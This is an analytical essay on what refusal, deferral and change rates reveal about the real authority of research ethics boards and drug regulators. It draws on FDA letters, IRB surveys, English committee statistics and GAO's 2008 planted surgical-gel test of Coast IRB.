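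Revision and resubmission can raise or lower a refusal rate, depending on how refusals are counted. A World Health Organization committee checks the quality of the organisation's guidelines before publication. According to *Common issues raised during the quality assurance process of WHO guidelines*, it eventually approved 86 percent of the final guidelines it had first turned down, usually within a couple of months. Counting every submission therefore gives a much higher refusal rate than counting only final outcomes. Neither rate measures how much the guidelines improved between refusal and approval.

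Counting easy cases lowers a board's refusal rate. If a board refuses 10 of 100 risky new trials and approves 900 small amendments, its rate is 1 percent. The distortion is worse when some reviewers can't refuse, as with the lone reviewers who handle low-risk studies for ethics boards. Suppose a board refused none of its 356 applications. If every application could have been refused, that record would be about 36 times as likely from a board that never refuses as from one that refuses 1 percent of applications. If lone reviewers had handled 300 of them, only 56 decisions could have ended in refusal, and the record would be only about 1.8 times as likely.

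A weak legal standard also lowers the refusal rate. A board may apply the standard diligently and still approve projects that its critics would have stopped. The critics' complaint is then with whoever wrote the standard.

Reviewers may also approve more readily when they expect someone else to catch mistakes. Joanne Less of the FDA told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that a study of a high-risk device needs the agency's approval as well as an ethics board's. Jerry Menikoff, the head of the federal office that oversees research on people, pointed out that panels of scientists vet proposals for federally funded research and that barely a fifth get money. Boards can also schedule another review of a study after a few months. These safeguards make an approval less risky, so a sensible board might refuse less often. But each reviewer may rely on the others, with the result that none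 looks closely.

A single board's refusal rate is hard to interpret if applicants can choose their reviewer. In 1998 the HHS inspector general reported hearing of a few sponsors and researchers who disliked one ethics board's (IRB's) review and switched to another without telling it about the first. The FDA considered making applicants disclose earlier reviews but dropped the idea in a 2006 notice, concluding that such "IRB shopping" either didn't occur or wasn't serious enough to need a rule. Most of the 55 comments it received reported little or no first-hand knowledge of the practice. That is weak evidence that shopping is rare, since boards can't easily notice a switch that applicants don't have to mention. Shopping lowers the refusal rate at lenient boards. It raises the rate at strict boards if applicants try them first, but lowers it once applicants learn to avoid them.

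Secrecy usually makes the public count of refusals too low. The FDA generally may not disclose refuse-to-file letters for unapproved drugs, and Chahal and colleagues found that companies disclosed only 16 of 103. If the FDA decides not to approve a drug after a full review, it explains why in a "complete response letter". When companies announced these decisions, they left out 85 percent of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness, according to a 2015 analysis cited by the FDA.

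In September 2025 the FDA promised to publish new refusal letters promptly and released 89 previously unpublished ones. It suspended the practice in April 2026, after an unnamed drug company filed a petition, and posted another 14 letters in July, Fierce Biotech reported. The jumps in the number of published refusals over those months had little to do with how strictly the agency reviewed drugs.

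### High rates

A 30 percent refusal rate shows that a board doesn't approve everything, but not that it protects anyone, since many of its applicants may be careless. *An Evaluation of US Food and Drug Administration's Program* examined 260 applications for HIV drugs intended for poorer countries. The FDA sent at least one complete response letter for 37 percent of them, most often because of manufacturing and chemistry problems. That rate is far higher than at most ethics boards, but much of it probably reflects how well the manufacturers had prepared. In about a quarter of the refuse-to-file letters, the FDA noted that the company had ignored advice it received before applying.

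Reviewers' errors can also raise a body's veto rate. In the submission model, doubling the size of the reviewer's errors doubles the strict body's veto rate from 5 to 10 percent, even though its standard stays the same. Every project it refuses in that example met the standard, because no one submitted the projects that fell short. A critic who ranked bodies by veto rate would therefore give the more error-prone body the better score.

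Reviewers sometimes disagree about similar evidence. Lexchin found four drugs for which companies gave Health Canada and the FDA similar information. The FDA approved all four, but the companies withdrew them in Canada. The outcomes alone don't show whether Canada was stricter or the decisions were partly arbitrary.

If outsiders judge a board by its veto rate, the board and its applicants have a reason to manufacture refusals. If an AI company's safety committee had approved 100 releases and refused none, product teams could submit five versions they never meant to release so that the committee could refuse them. Its veto rate would rise to 4.8 percent without any change to the 100 real releases. More subtly, the committee could record a request for more tests as a refusal, then approve a new application. A regulator under pressure to look friendly to business could instead lower its veto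 rate by persuading applicants to withdraw before it has to refuse them.

### Observations that would carry more weight

The most informative observations are those that are much more likely from a board with real authority than from one without it, or the reverse. Planted applications can provide such observations because the tester knows they should be rejected. Suppose an attentive board would reject a seriously flawed proposal 80 percent of the time and an inattentive one 10 percent of the time. An approval then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of inattention (0.9/0.2), and a rejection has a ratio of 8 in favour of attention (0.8/0.1). These percentages are guesses, but if they are roughly right, a single test such as GAO's fictitious device study is stronger evidence than 356 decisions without a refusal when the assumed refusal rate is 0.1 percent. However, the test measures scrutiny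 more than authority, because a board that rejects a stranger's bad proposal may still give in to its biggest client.

The reasons for refusals help to distinguish serious review from paperwork. Of the 644 reasons that Chahal and colleagues found in refuse-to-file letters, 84.5 percent concerned scientific deficiencies, and the rest concerned legal matters or how companies had organised their applications. Four companies insisted on a full review despite the letter, and the FDA approved none of their drugs. This outcome is only limited support for the initial refusals, because the same agency made both decisions.

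Later events provide a more independent check. The FDA approved the weight-loss drug lorcaserin in 2012. In 2018 a company withdrew the drug from review in Canada because it couldn't answer Health Canada's questions about the data, and in 2020 the drug came off the American market for safety reasons. Health Canada published few details, so its questions may not have concerned the same safety problem, but a regulator that didn't look closely probably wouldn't have raised them.

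Drafts of a trial plan can show what a board changed. If a neurologist asked to treat 200 people at home and the board allowed 40 in a ward, an observer with both versions can see that the risk fell. Their letters would show whether the neurologist had resisted the change or had planned the smaller trial all along.

The strongest evidence that a board has real authority is probably a refusal that held even though the applicant, and preferably the applicant's superiors, badly wanted to go ahead. A rubber-stamping or captured board would very rarely produce such a refusal, so a single well-documented case could outweigh hundreds of routine approvals. The case is weaker evidence if the organisation chose which case to publish, because a company with a weak board would also want to publicise its one refusal.

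## Counts of refusals, deferrals and changes at research ethics boards

Researchers have been counting the decisions of ethics boards since 1969. In almost every count, the boards refused very few applications, usually under 5 percent. The share of studies they changed or sent back varied much more between counts, from about an eighth to nearly all.

### The American surveys

The earliest known survey covered 300 boards that reviewed biomedical research. According to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, Barber and three colleagues interviewed one person at each institution in 1969 and found that 34 percent of the boards had never modified or rejected a project. A board can go without refusing anything because researchers submit only projects they expect it to approve, but this is a poor explanation for never changing anything, since few researchers can predict every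 safeguard or wording a committee will want. Some of those boards may have had little to review, though, since three in ten did not exist before 1966, when the US Public Health Service began to require committee review.

Gray, Cooke and Tannenbaum (1978) studied boards at 61 institutions for a national commission on research ethics, interviewing more than 2,000 researchers whose proposals had gone to a board in the year to June 1975. The boards had modified or asked for more information about half of the projects, approved 44 percent as submitted, and rejected hardly any. *Evaluation of NIH Implementation of Section 491* (Bell, Whiton and Connelly, 1998) puts the number of rejections at about 20 out of 2,500, or 0.8 percent.

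The survey's average refusal rate helps a little in interpreting records with no refusals, which depends on the rate one assumes for a board with real authority. The average board in the 1970s survey reviewed 43 proposals a year. At a refusal rate of 0.8 percent, it would refuse about one proposal every three years and none in 71 percent of years, so a single year without a refusal is almost no evidence that a board of that size lacks real authority. But the survey average doesn't show how often a board with real authority would refuse proposals, because some of the surveyed boards may have been rubber-stamping them.

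Grunder's 1982 survey of 341 board chairs found similar results. For every 133 proposals, boards returned about 52 for revision and rejected one, and researchers withdrew two. Boards received an average of 133 applications a year, so these figures appear to describe a typical board's year.

Cleary (1987) asked the heads of 115 political science departments about their dealings with ethics boards, and 54 replied. They reported 159 protocols cleared without change, 22 cleared after changes and none denied. Political scientists mostly ask people questions, so the boards may have had little reason to refuse. Department heads also might not have heard about colleagues who dropped a study after talking to the board. Even with so few changes, 19 of the 25 heads who answered the question thought the boards had increased protection for research subjects.

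Bell and colleagues surveyed the 491 larger American boards about 1995 for the National Institutes of Health (NIH). That year, 34 percent of the boards approved nothing as submitted, and 73 percent approved no more than a quarter of their protocols without changes. But when Bell's team asked researchers about one particular protocol, only 43 percent said they had modified it because of the board.

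These answers are hard to reconcile, because if most boards changed at least three quarters of what they received, more than 43 percent of researchers should have noticed. Part of the gap may arise because one figure counts protocols while the other counts boards, giving a board with 15 applications a year the same weight as one with 500. Boards may also have recorded requests for clarification as changes when researchers saw them as questions to answer. Whatever the cause, boards probably overstate how much they change.

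A count of refusals also leaves out studies stopped after approval. In the survey, 37 percent of boards had suspended or terminated at least one previously approved study in their latest full year. Of the chairs who reported this, 48 percent said a researcher had failed to get approval to continue and 19 percent cited harm to a subject. Stopping a study in progress is good evidence of authority, since the researcher has already spent money on it, but many of these cases were about late renewals. A third of chairs had learned of at least one study that began without the board's approval, and they thought this was usually because the researcher didn't know approval was necessary.

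### One hospital, four veto rates

Rowan Chlebowski's *How Many Protocols Are Deferred?* (1984) followed one board at a university-affiliated teaching hospital for 12 months. Of 168 new protocols, the board approved 27.9 percent without comment and 64.4 percent with comments, deferred the remaining 13, and disapproved none. Researchers later dropped four of the deferred protocols and resubmitted the other nine, all of which the board approved.

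| What counts as a veto | Protocols | Share of 168 |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | 0 | 0% |
| Deferral after which the researcher dropped the study | 4 | 2.4% |
| Any deferral | 13 | 7.7% |
| Anything except approval without comment | 121 | 72% |

The count of zero refusals is not very informative, because a board that refused 0.8 percent of its applications, as in the 1970s survey, would still refuse none of 168 about a quarter of the time. The 72 percent figure is not much more informative, because a "comment" could be a request to halve the dose or to fix a typing error.

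The 13 deferrals are more useful because Chlebowski gave reasons for them, and those reasons show that somebody had read the protocol. In some cases the board thought the study was unlikely to answer its question, which made it hard to say whether the risks were worth taking. In others, the consent form had major problems or the lay members worried that participants lacked protection.

The strength of the deferrals as evidence against rubber-stamping depends on how often a rubber-stamping board would defer protocols. Suppose an attentive board defers 8 percent and a rubber-stamping board defers 1 percent, for missing pages and the like. Thirteen deferrals in 168 would be about 6 million times as likely from the attentive board. If the rubber-stamping board were strict about paperwork and deferred 5 percent, the ratio would fall to about 3. The reasons Chlebowski listed make the first comparison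 more relevant, although a board's own list of reasons is not an independent check.

This scrutiny still falls short of real authority. Nobody recorded how much the nine resubmitted protocols had changed, or why researchers dropped the other four. The board stopped 2.4 percent of the studies it saw if those four would otherwise have gone ahead, but it may have stopped none if their funding had fallen through. The board was unanimous in 97 percent of cases, so the minutes would rarely show a member arguing for refusal and being outvoted.

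### Counts from other countries

England has 64 research ethics committees, whose volunteer members review health studies under a public body called the Health Research Authority. A committee can approve a study (with or without conditions), refuse it, or give a "provisional opinion", which requires the researcher to first supply information or deal with an ethical problem. The Health Research Authority's *Annual report research ethics committees (RECs) England* shows that in the year to March 2024, full committees gave provisional opinions on 70 percent of the studies that were not drug trials.

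A provisional opinion is a deferral, so England's deferral rate looks nine times as high as the 7.7 percent at Chlebowski's hospital. Much of the difference probably comes from how the decisions are labeled, because an English committee that wants answers before it decides gives a provisional opinion, while the hospital's board might have approved the same study with comments.

Counting provisional opinions as deferrals can be misleading for drug trials, because committees must give one to every trial at first review. The applicant has to receive the final ethics decision together with the medicines regulator's. Of 608 drug trials that received provisional opinions in 2023–24, committees later approved 574 and refused 27. The deferral rate was therefore 100 percent, while the refusal rate was about 4.5 percent of the trials decided. The refusal rate seems stable. In 2025–26, 4 percent of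 ethics reviews of drug trials ended in refusal, according to the Health Research Authority's *Performance report* (2026).

That is more than five times the American rate from the 1970s. Drug trials are riskier than the average study, which may be enough to explain the difference. English committees might also refuse more readily because a refused applicant can ask a second committee to review the same application. Seven applicants did so in 2023–24. Two had to submit new applications because of the number of changes needed. Of the other five, the second committee approved four and refused one. Some refusals clearly depended on which committee got the application, but researchers presumably appeal when they have a good case, so this doesn't mean that most refusals are mistakes.

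The table below adds a national study of 25 committees, *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees*, and several counts from single boards. The single-board counts come from *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military*, *Regulatory, scientific, and ethical issues arising from institutional activity* (which covers an Italian committee), and *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*. Only the last row, from *Latent variable modeling and its implications for institutional review board review*, has a high rate.

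| Boards and period | Decided | Refused | Refusal rate | Changed or sent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 25 committees, 1994 | 1,077 | 16 | 1.5% | 69% of approvals |
| Israeli military, 2013–15 | 321 | 19 | 5.9% | 44% of approvals |
| Italy, one committee, 2014–18 | 822 | 20 | 2.4% | 45.5% |
| Kyrgyzstan, one committee, 2018–22 | 137 | 0 | 0% | 45% |
| England, drug trials, 2023–24 | 601 | 27 | 4.5% | all, by rule |
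| One institution's board, five years | 215 | 56 | 26% | not given |

The refusal column understates how many studies failed to gain approval. In France, researchers withdrew 48 protocols before approval, three times as many as the committees rejected. In the Israeli military, a preparatory office screens each proposal before the board meets, and it turned away 13 that it thought could never meet ethical or scientific standards. Counting those as refusals raises the refusal rate from 5.9 to 9.6 percent. Another military with the same standards but no such office would appear stricter, because its board would have to refuse such proposals itself.

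The Italian committee refused none of 61 protocols in 2014, 10 of 159 in 2016 and none of 207 in 2018. Over the same period, the share it sent back for revision rose from 21 to 57.5 percent. Refusals alone would therefore suggest that the committee had become more lenient by 2018, when its revision rate was highest. The main reasons for revision were legal and administrative points, information for patients and privacy, so the rise does not necessarily mean that members were examining medical risk more closely.

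The board in the last row did not approve 26 percent of proposals, but it may not have refused them all. The unapproved proposals went through more rounds of revision and took longer than the approved ones, so researchers may have abandoned some of them. The board also turned down its own institution's researchers more often than outsiders. Favouritism towards colleagues would produce the opposite pattern, unless outsiders submitted better applications.

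### Cases that reviewers can't refuse

Of the 56 unapproved proposals at that board, 50 had gone through expedited review, the quicker route for low-risk studies. In the United States, Section 46.110 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) doesn't allow expedited reviewers to disapprove a study, so expedited cases lower an American board's refusal rate however strict its reviewers are.

At current caseloads, a board's refusal rate depends heavily on which submissions are counted. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) lists 122 new submissions that reached a final decision in the third quarter of 2026. Nine went to the full board, 32 had expedited review and 81 were exempt from the ordinary requirements. If the board had refused one of its nine, the refusal rate would have been 11 percent of full-board submissions but 0.8 percent of all submissions. The university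 publishes how long the decisions took but not how many were disapprovals.

Bell and colleagues estimated that 58 percent of initial reviews at the boards they surveyed went to the full board in 1995. Suppose full boards refused 1 percent of the new studies they reviewed then and refuse 1 percent now. With the 1995 mix of cases, the refusal rate across all new submissions would be 0.58 percent. With Boston University's mix, it would be 0.07 percent, an eightfold fall with no change in strictness. Three months of data from one university can't represent the whole country, and a full board that sees only the riskiest studies might refuse more of them. Still, comparing refusal rates across decades requires knowing how many cases went to reviewers who couldn't refuse them.

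Britain has a lighter route, called proportionate review, for studies without significant ethical issues. If a sub-committee finds such an issue, it can give "no opinion", which sends the study to a full committee. The Health Research Authority's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* reports that the number of studies on this route rose 12.3 percent in 2025. Final opinions of all kinds rose only 3.1 percent, to 3,990, according to the authority's *Research Ethics Committee review* (2026).

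Easy cases also lower the overall rate of changes. In Bell and colleagues' survey, 24 percent of researchers modified their protocols after expedited review, compared with 49 percent after review by the full board.

### Whether the changes matter

Defenders of ethics boards usually cite changes as evidence of the boards' authority, because changes are far more common than refusals. The strength of that evidence depends on what the boards change, which is mostly consent forms. Among researchers who told Bell and colleagues that they had modified a protocol, 78 percent had altered the consent form, 11 percent the recruitment of subjects and 6 percent the scientific design. For studies running at several sites, 54 percent of boards required new consent wording in at least half of the protocols that came to them from elsewhere, but only 3 percent required changes to the research procedures that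 often.

A better consent form could help research subjects a lot, since people who understand a risk can decline it. But Gray and his colleagues compared consent forms before and after review and found no significant difference in how readable or complete they were. Hammerschmidt and Keane made a similar comparison in 1992 and found that review didn't improve any form by more than one school grade of reading difficulty. The forms remained too hard for most of the people who would have to sign them. The boards in these studies certainly intervened, and the counts reflect that, but on these measures the subjects got little from it. The measures are narrow, however, since a form can warn of a newly noticed risk in sentences that are just as hard to read as before.

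For *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule*, Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues observed and recorded 20 board meetings at 10 leading academic medical centres between 2006 and 2009. They transcribed the discussions of 104 protocols and checked which approval criteria came up. Members discussed informed consent in 98 percent of the reviews, but discussed other criteria required by the regulations far less often.

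Boards that don't discuss criteria other than consent aren't necessarily neglecting them, because the regulations require members to find that each criterion is met but not to discuss it. If an application already had a sound plan for monitoring the data, silence could mean that everyone had read the plan and was satisfied. It could equally mean that nobody had looked. The researchers therefore also checked which criteria the applications addressed. In *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, Lidz later described the discussions as thoughtful and serious, but said they "just sometimes don't cover everything."

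In 1995, boards with the fewest cases spent an average of 21 minutes of meeting time on each new study that went to the full board, while boards with the most cases spent three. Busy boards had more staff and often had one or two members study each protocol beforehand, so most of the work happened outside the meeting. But the short meeting time limited how much the other members could contribute.

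In the 1995 survey, 39 percent of researchers said that the initial review had strengthened the protection of subjects in their study (33 percent somewhat, 6 percent considerably). Sixty percent said it had made no difference, and 1 percent said it had weakened the protection. Those who had modified their protocols were about one and a half times as likely to report an improvement. The 39 percent is more persuasive than the near-unanimous approval that chairs and members gave their own boards, because applicants have some reason to play down a board's contribution.

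Another way to test boards is to have other people review the studies they approved. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a federal panel that reported in the mid-1990s, sampled 125 studies that federal agencies had approved and funded between 1990 and 1993. Two people rated each study's documents from 1 (no ethical concerns) to 5 (serious concerns). They gave 68 percent of the studies a 1 or 2 and 14 percent a 4 or 5. All the studies rated 4 or 5 carried more than minimal risk. One problem was consent forms that suggested an experimental drug might help patients when this was very unlikely.

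This counts against the defence, because boards spend most of their effort on consent forms. It isn't a failure rate for boards in general, though, since two thirds of the sample involved radiation and the raters worked from paperwork, which may not have recorded what a board settled with a researcher in conversation. Investigators can run a more controlled test by submitting deliberately flawed proposals to boards.

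Very little research examines what happened to the people in the reviewed studies. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research* found 198 papers on the quality and effectiveness of ethics review. About three quarters assessed administrative processes, and only seven focused on research participants.

### Delay as a sign of scrutiny

A long wait for approval can make a researcher lose a grant or a season of recruitment, and it may look like evidence of careful review. The French study gives some support for this, since protocols that committees approved directly took a median of 16 days, those with minor changes took 27 and those with major changes took 48. But part of the extra time went to researchers rewriting their protocols. The analysis of times also left out protocols that committees rejected or researchers withdrew, where delay might have mattered most.

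Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards*, looked for the causes of approval delays in 807 clinical trials that five University of California campuses approved in 2014. Approval took longer where each staff member handled more protocols and where fewer staff were professionally certified. It also took longer when other offices had to sign off, for example on biological safety or on which costs insurers would cover. At two campuses, half of the trials needed three or more of these extra reviews, and the median approval time was 85 days. At the other three, 15 percent of trials needed that many, and the median was 58 days.

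Review times differed between committees even within one university. Three of the 15 committees handled 30 percent of the large multisite trials that the study compared but produced 82 percent of the unusually slow reviews. Their median review time was 57 days, against 28.5 for the rest. The slow committees may have been more careful. Caligiuri and colleagues suggest that these committees may also have had less expertise and so asked more questions, or that their members may have competed to find errors. The study didn't measure the quality of review, so it can't separate these explanations.

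The median time to approval at the five campuses fell from 103 days in the first quarter of the study to 62 in the third, while the boards were getting monthly feedback on their data. Part of the fall may be an artefact, because the study counted only trials that a board both received and approved during 2014. This would often have excluded slow trials submitted in September but not equally slow ones submitted in January.

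The University of Southern California's *HRPP Five Year Analysis* (2024) reports that approval times for new studies fell by an average of 23 percent over five years, as the number of staff rose from 17 to 23. Nothing in those figures suggests that reviewers became less careful, and more staff could mean a closer look at each application.

The reported length of a delay depends on whose time it includes. According to the University of Minnesota's *IRB Performance & Metrics*, the main American accrediting body for these programmes now measures from submission until the researcher has satisfied every condition for approval. This combines the board's time with the researcher's. Boston University reports them separately. In the third quarter of 2026, new full-board studies there spent a median of 21 days with the board and one day with the researcher. One expedited study spent 101 days with the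 researcher, and most of that wait is not evidence of how closely the reviewer examined the study.

English research ethics committees show that reviewers can work quickly and still refuse trials. In 2025–26 they gave a final opinion on every drug trial within the legal limit of 60 days and refused 4 percent. Two years earlier, they met the limit for 98 percent of drug trials and refused about the same share.

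## Flawed proposals planted to test reviewers

A board may approve nearly everything because researchers don't submit their worst ideas. A planted application rules out this explanation because the tester chooses what the board receives.

In the submission model, a lax body with a bar of 0.2 had a higher veto rate than a strict one with a bar of 0.5. If a tester sends both bodies a flawed project of quality 0.3, the strict one always refuses it and the lax one always approves it, so the tester can rank them correctly from a single application. But this works only if the project's quality falls between the two bars. Both bodies would refuse a project of quality 0.05 and approve one of 0.7.

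### The surgical gel

In 2008 GAO investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher and a gel called Adhesiabloc, which was supposed to reduce adhesions (internal scar tissue) after abdominal surgery. In the proposed study, someone other than the surgeon would pour a litre of the gel into a woman's abdomen at the end of her operation. The application named only one ingredient, which made up 2.5 percent of the gel. It mentioned animal tests without giving results, and it left out who made the gel and which surgeons would take part. The researcher's forged Virginia medical licence was dated 1990, although doctors there must renew their licences every two years.

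GAO sent the proposal to three independent boards. Kutz testified that the investigators searched online and picked boards that required less initial paperwork than others. One of the boards, Coast IRB, also attracted their attention by offering a discount coupon.

Coast approved the study 7 to 0. The doctor who examined it for the other members called the gel "probably very safe". The chairman of the House Energy and Commerce subcommittee that investigated said the head of Coast's board admitted voting for the study without reading the full protocol. The board did ask for one change, a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level, so an ordinary survey would have counted the study among the modifications that defenders of ethics boards cite.

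The other two boards, Fox and Argus, saw the problems at once. Fox's manager called the protocol "junk", worried that the gel could cause infections, and asked for the animal results. She never passed it to the board, because she didn't want to waste the members' time. Argus's board voted unanimously against it, and a member who claimed 15 years' experience there called it the riskiest thing he had seen.

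GAO then withdrew both applications because its investigators couldn't answer the two boards' questions. Fox's board had never voted, so it had no refusal to count, and Argus could have logged its case as a withdrawal. If it did, the three boards' official records would show only one decision, Coast's approval, and therefore a veto rate of zero.

The comparison between the boards is imperfect because GAO gave Coast a false FDA clearance number for the gel, and Kutz's testimony suggests that the other two boards didn't get one. In its minutes, Coast treated the clearance as a reason to skip a risk assessment. But a search of the FDA's public database would have shown that the clearance claim was false. Coast's reviewing doctor had also wondered whether it was true, and told his colleagues by email that he would recommend approval either way.

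Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told the committee that an outside laboratory had found no sound scientific basis for calling the gel's ingredients unsafe at the planned dose. Coast had requested that opinion only days before the hearing, about five months after the approval. GAO never checked the other boards' warnings about the danger, so nobody established that the gel would have hurt anyone. Approving the application was a failure of review either way, because it contained no evidence that the gel was safe.

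### One dissent in 2,492 votes

The count of 356 approvals without a refusal came from five years of records the committee requested from Coast. Congressman Edward Markey, who read out the totals, said that all seven members had voted in favour every time but one, when one member dissented. That is one vote against out of 2,492. Some news outlets reported that Coast had rejected one study, but the hearing transcript records only the dissenting vote.

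Dueber replied that Markey was probably looking at "audit numbers" and that Coast had approved more studies than that. He understood that Coast had declined some protocols but didn't know how many, and he promised a full list. If the 356 were approved studies that Coast had picked for audit, the lack of refusals among them would not be evidence of how often Coast refused studies, because no refused study could have been included.

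That objection does less to explain the lack of dissent, since members can vote against a study that passes. The teaching hospital board that Chlebowski followed in the 1980s voted unanimously in 97 percent of cases. If Coast's members had split as often, the chance of at most one split vote in 356 would have been about 1 in 4,000. Some boards talk until everyone agrees before they vote, so a unanimous vote can follow an argument. In the gel case, however, the minutes of the discussion were only about a paragraph long.

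FDA inspectors visited Coast four times before the hearing and found minor violations on the first three visits. After the fourth, in 2007, the agency sent a warning letter because Coast had let someone with only a high school education conduct an expedited review. Inspectors usually choose two or three studies and follow them through the board's files. This can show whether a board followed its procedures, but it is a weak test of the members' judgement.

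Coast could have caught the fraud. Once the committee asked for documents about the study, a team at Coast found in three or four hours that the company and the licence were fake. Coast closed soon after the hearing.

### How far one test moves the odds

Even if Markey's figures were complete, the strength of 356 approvals in a row as evidence would depend on how often a board with real authority refuses ordinary applications. A test with a planted application doesn't depend on that rate, but it does require a guess about how often such a board would catch the flaw.

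If a board with real authority would catch the flaw 80 percent of the time, it would approve the proposal the other 20 percent. A board that never refuses would always approve it, so an approval is five times as likely from a board of that kind. The table starts from even odds and treats the two kinds of evidence as independent.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the board never refuses |
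|---|---|---|
| 356 approvals, compared with a 1% refusal rate | 36 | 97% |
| 356 approvals, compared with a 0.1% refusal rate | 1.4 | 59% |
| One planted application approved | 5 | 83% |
| Both, with a 1% refusal rate | about 180 | 99.4% |
| Both, with a 0.1% refusal rate | about 7 | 88% |

Approving three planted proposals in a row would give a ratio of 125, more than 356 ordinary approvals give in either case. This holds only if the three approvals are independent. If the same doctor examined all three proposals and the other members followed his advice, the second and third approvals would add little evidence.

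GAO's results are weak evidence of whether 80 percent is a good guess. Two of the three boards caught the flaws, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 9 to 99 percent for the true detection rate. Dueber complained about the small sample and asked why GAO hadn't selected "40 or 50 of them". He was right as far as ethics boards in general are concerned. If 33 out of 50 boards had caught the flaws, the interval would have narrowed to roughly 51 to 79 percent. GAO also preferred boards that required little paperwork, which is another reason not to generalise, although a dishonest company might well choose its reviewers the same way. Kutz said he couldn't tell whether GAO had found isolated cases or signs of a much larger problem.

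The small sample does much less to excuse Coast itself, because the reactions of Fox and Argus showed that a reasonably careful reader could see what was wrong. Coast's mistake would have looked ordinary if forty other boards had also approved the gel.

When the planted flaw is obvious, an approval is stronger evidence about a board than a rejection. Suppose an attentive board would reject the gel 95 percent of the time and a careless one half the time. An approval would then be ten times as likely from a careless board as from an attentive one, while a rejection would be less than twice as likely from an attentive board as from a careless one. On those numbers, GAO's test is strong evidence against Coast but only weak evidence in favour of Fox and Argus.

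### Boards that knew about the test

The best-known academic version of this experiment used no deception. For their 1982 paper *Inconsistency and Institutional Review Boards*, Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent the same three research protocols to the ethics boards of 32 major universities with medical colleges. Each protocol had serious ethical problems, flaws in its scientific design and an incomplete consent form. Twenty-two boards agreed to review them and write down their judgements.

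Accounts of the results conflict. The National Academies summary states that "a substantial number approved the flawed designs", but gives no count. Approving a design may not have meant letting the study go ahead. The same summary reports that the boards objected fairly consistently to the consent forms, and a board can accept a study's design but withhold approval until the researcher fixes the form.

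The boards were less consistent about what was wrong with the forms. A researcher who corrects only the defects a board lists could therefore end up with a form that still has others.

The chair of one participating board objected that judging scientific design wasn't the boards' job, though Goldman and Katz thought it was. If the chair was right, passing a badly designed study was not a failure of review. Boards still handle this question differently. In *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit*, Thomas Harter, a bioethicist who chairs a board, says federal rules set out criteria but let boards decide how best to apply them.

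The boards knew they were taking part in a study, so they may have read the protocols more carefully than usual, or less carefully because no patient would ever enrol. The ten boards that did not take part could have been the weakest or the busiest. The experiment is therefore better evidence of disagreement between boards than of how often a board misses a flaw in its normal work.

### One application, many committees

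Testers can also send one genuine application to several committees. They don't need to know the right decision, because they can compare the committees' decisions. Disagreements between committees also give some idea of how large reviewers' errors are, which was only assumed in the submission model.

England's Health Research Authority tests ethics committees with real applications that have already been through review. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed two of these tests. Fifteen committees considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections; nine gave provisional opinions and six refused it. Twenty considered a study of sleeping boxes for newborns who share a bed with their parents, and five refused it.

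Together the committees refused 11 out of 35 times, or 31 percent, whereas English committees refuse about 4 percent of real drug trials. The exercises probably exaggerate their strictness, because members couldn't question the researchers as they normally would, and a refusal had no consequences. A committee that refuses a study on paper might negotiate with a real applicant and then approve it. Such an approval could reflect sensible problem-solving or a committee giving way under pressure.

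The committees' reasons varied even more than their decisions. They raised 130 different themes about the herbal medicine trial, and only eight came up in more than half of the committees. Trace and Kolstoe could not work out from the minutes why some committees had refused the trial while others had asked for changes.

The test is more realistic when it is blind. For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (2016), Gale, Hyde and Modi submitted one application to 12 committees whose members didn't know that others were reviewing it. The proposed trial would compare two common practices, continuing and pausing milk feeds while premature babies receive blood transfusions. Its most contentious feature was enrolling babies unless their parents opted out.

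Nine committees approved the trial and three rejected it because they considered opt-out consent invalid. Two committees picked at random from the twelve would have agreed only 59 percent of the time. The applicants hadn't planted an error, and reasonable people disagree about this kind of consent, so neither group of committees clearly failed. But a refusal depended partly on which committee received the application.

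American boards have disagreed in much the same way over real multi-site studies. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, describes work by McWilliams and colleagues on 31 boards that reviewed the same genetic study and rated its risk anywhere from minimal to high. Seven of the boards used expedited review, so their reviewers couldn't have refused the study at that stage. *The Institutional Review Board as a Mirror of Scientific and Ethical Standards* (Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues, 1993) mentions identical proposals that one university approved unchanged and another in the same city amended or refused.

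Making boards more consistent would not necessarily make them better, since boards that approved everything would agree with each other perfectly. *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* describes a dilemma in which a fixed procedure guarantees consistency but excludes many morally relevant details, while discretion lets reviewers consider those details but produces inconsistent decisions.

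Plous and Herzog (2001) ran a similar test on the committees that review experiments on animals. They sent protocols that one institution's committee had already reviewed to committees elsewhere. According to *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research*, the home committees had approved almost all of the protocols, but the outside committees approved only a small percentage. Agreement between the two was no better than chance.

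That article concludes that committees favour their own colleagues, which would be a form of capture that ordinary refusal rates could not reveal. But home committees can also ask a colleague to explain an unclear passage, while the outsiders had only the documents. Reviewers found about 35 percent of the protocols mostly or entirely incomprehensible. The chance-level agreement is also weaker evidence against the committees than it seems. If one committee approves nearly everything, its approvals hardly distinguish between protocols, so no other committee's decisions can agree with them much more often than chance would predict.

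Another method is to re-rate studies that boards have already approved, as the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments did when it found serious concerns in 14 percent of its sample. These concerns included misleading consent forms, whether people had been free to say no, and whether researchers had enrolled people who couldn't properly decide for themselves. Re-rating needs no deception and covers real research, but it brings back the selection effect because the applicants chose what to submit. It can find studies that boards should have stopped, but it can't find sound ones that they refused because it covers only approved studies.

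### The costs of testing in secret

GAO's investigation lasted from January 2008 to March 2009 and involved a forged medical licence, an invented career history and a false regulatory clearance. Dueber called it an illegal fraud. He said Coast had spent more than $100,000 defending itself and would have to lay off at least five people. The deception also misled an FDA investigator who, according to Kutz, took the matter to federal prosecutors to seek charges after Coast reported the fake company.

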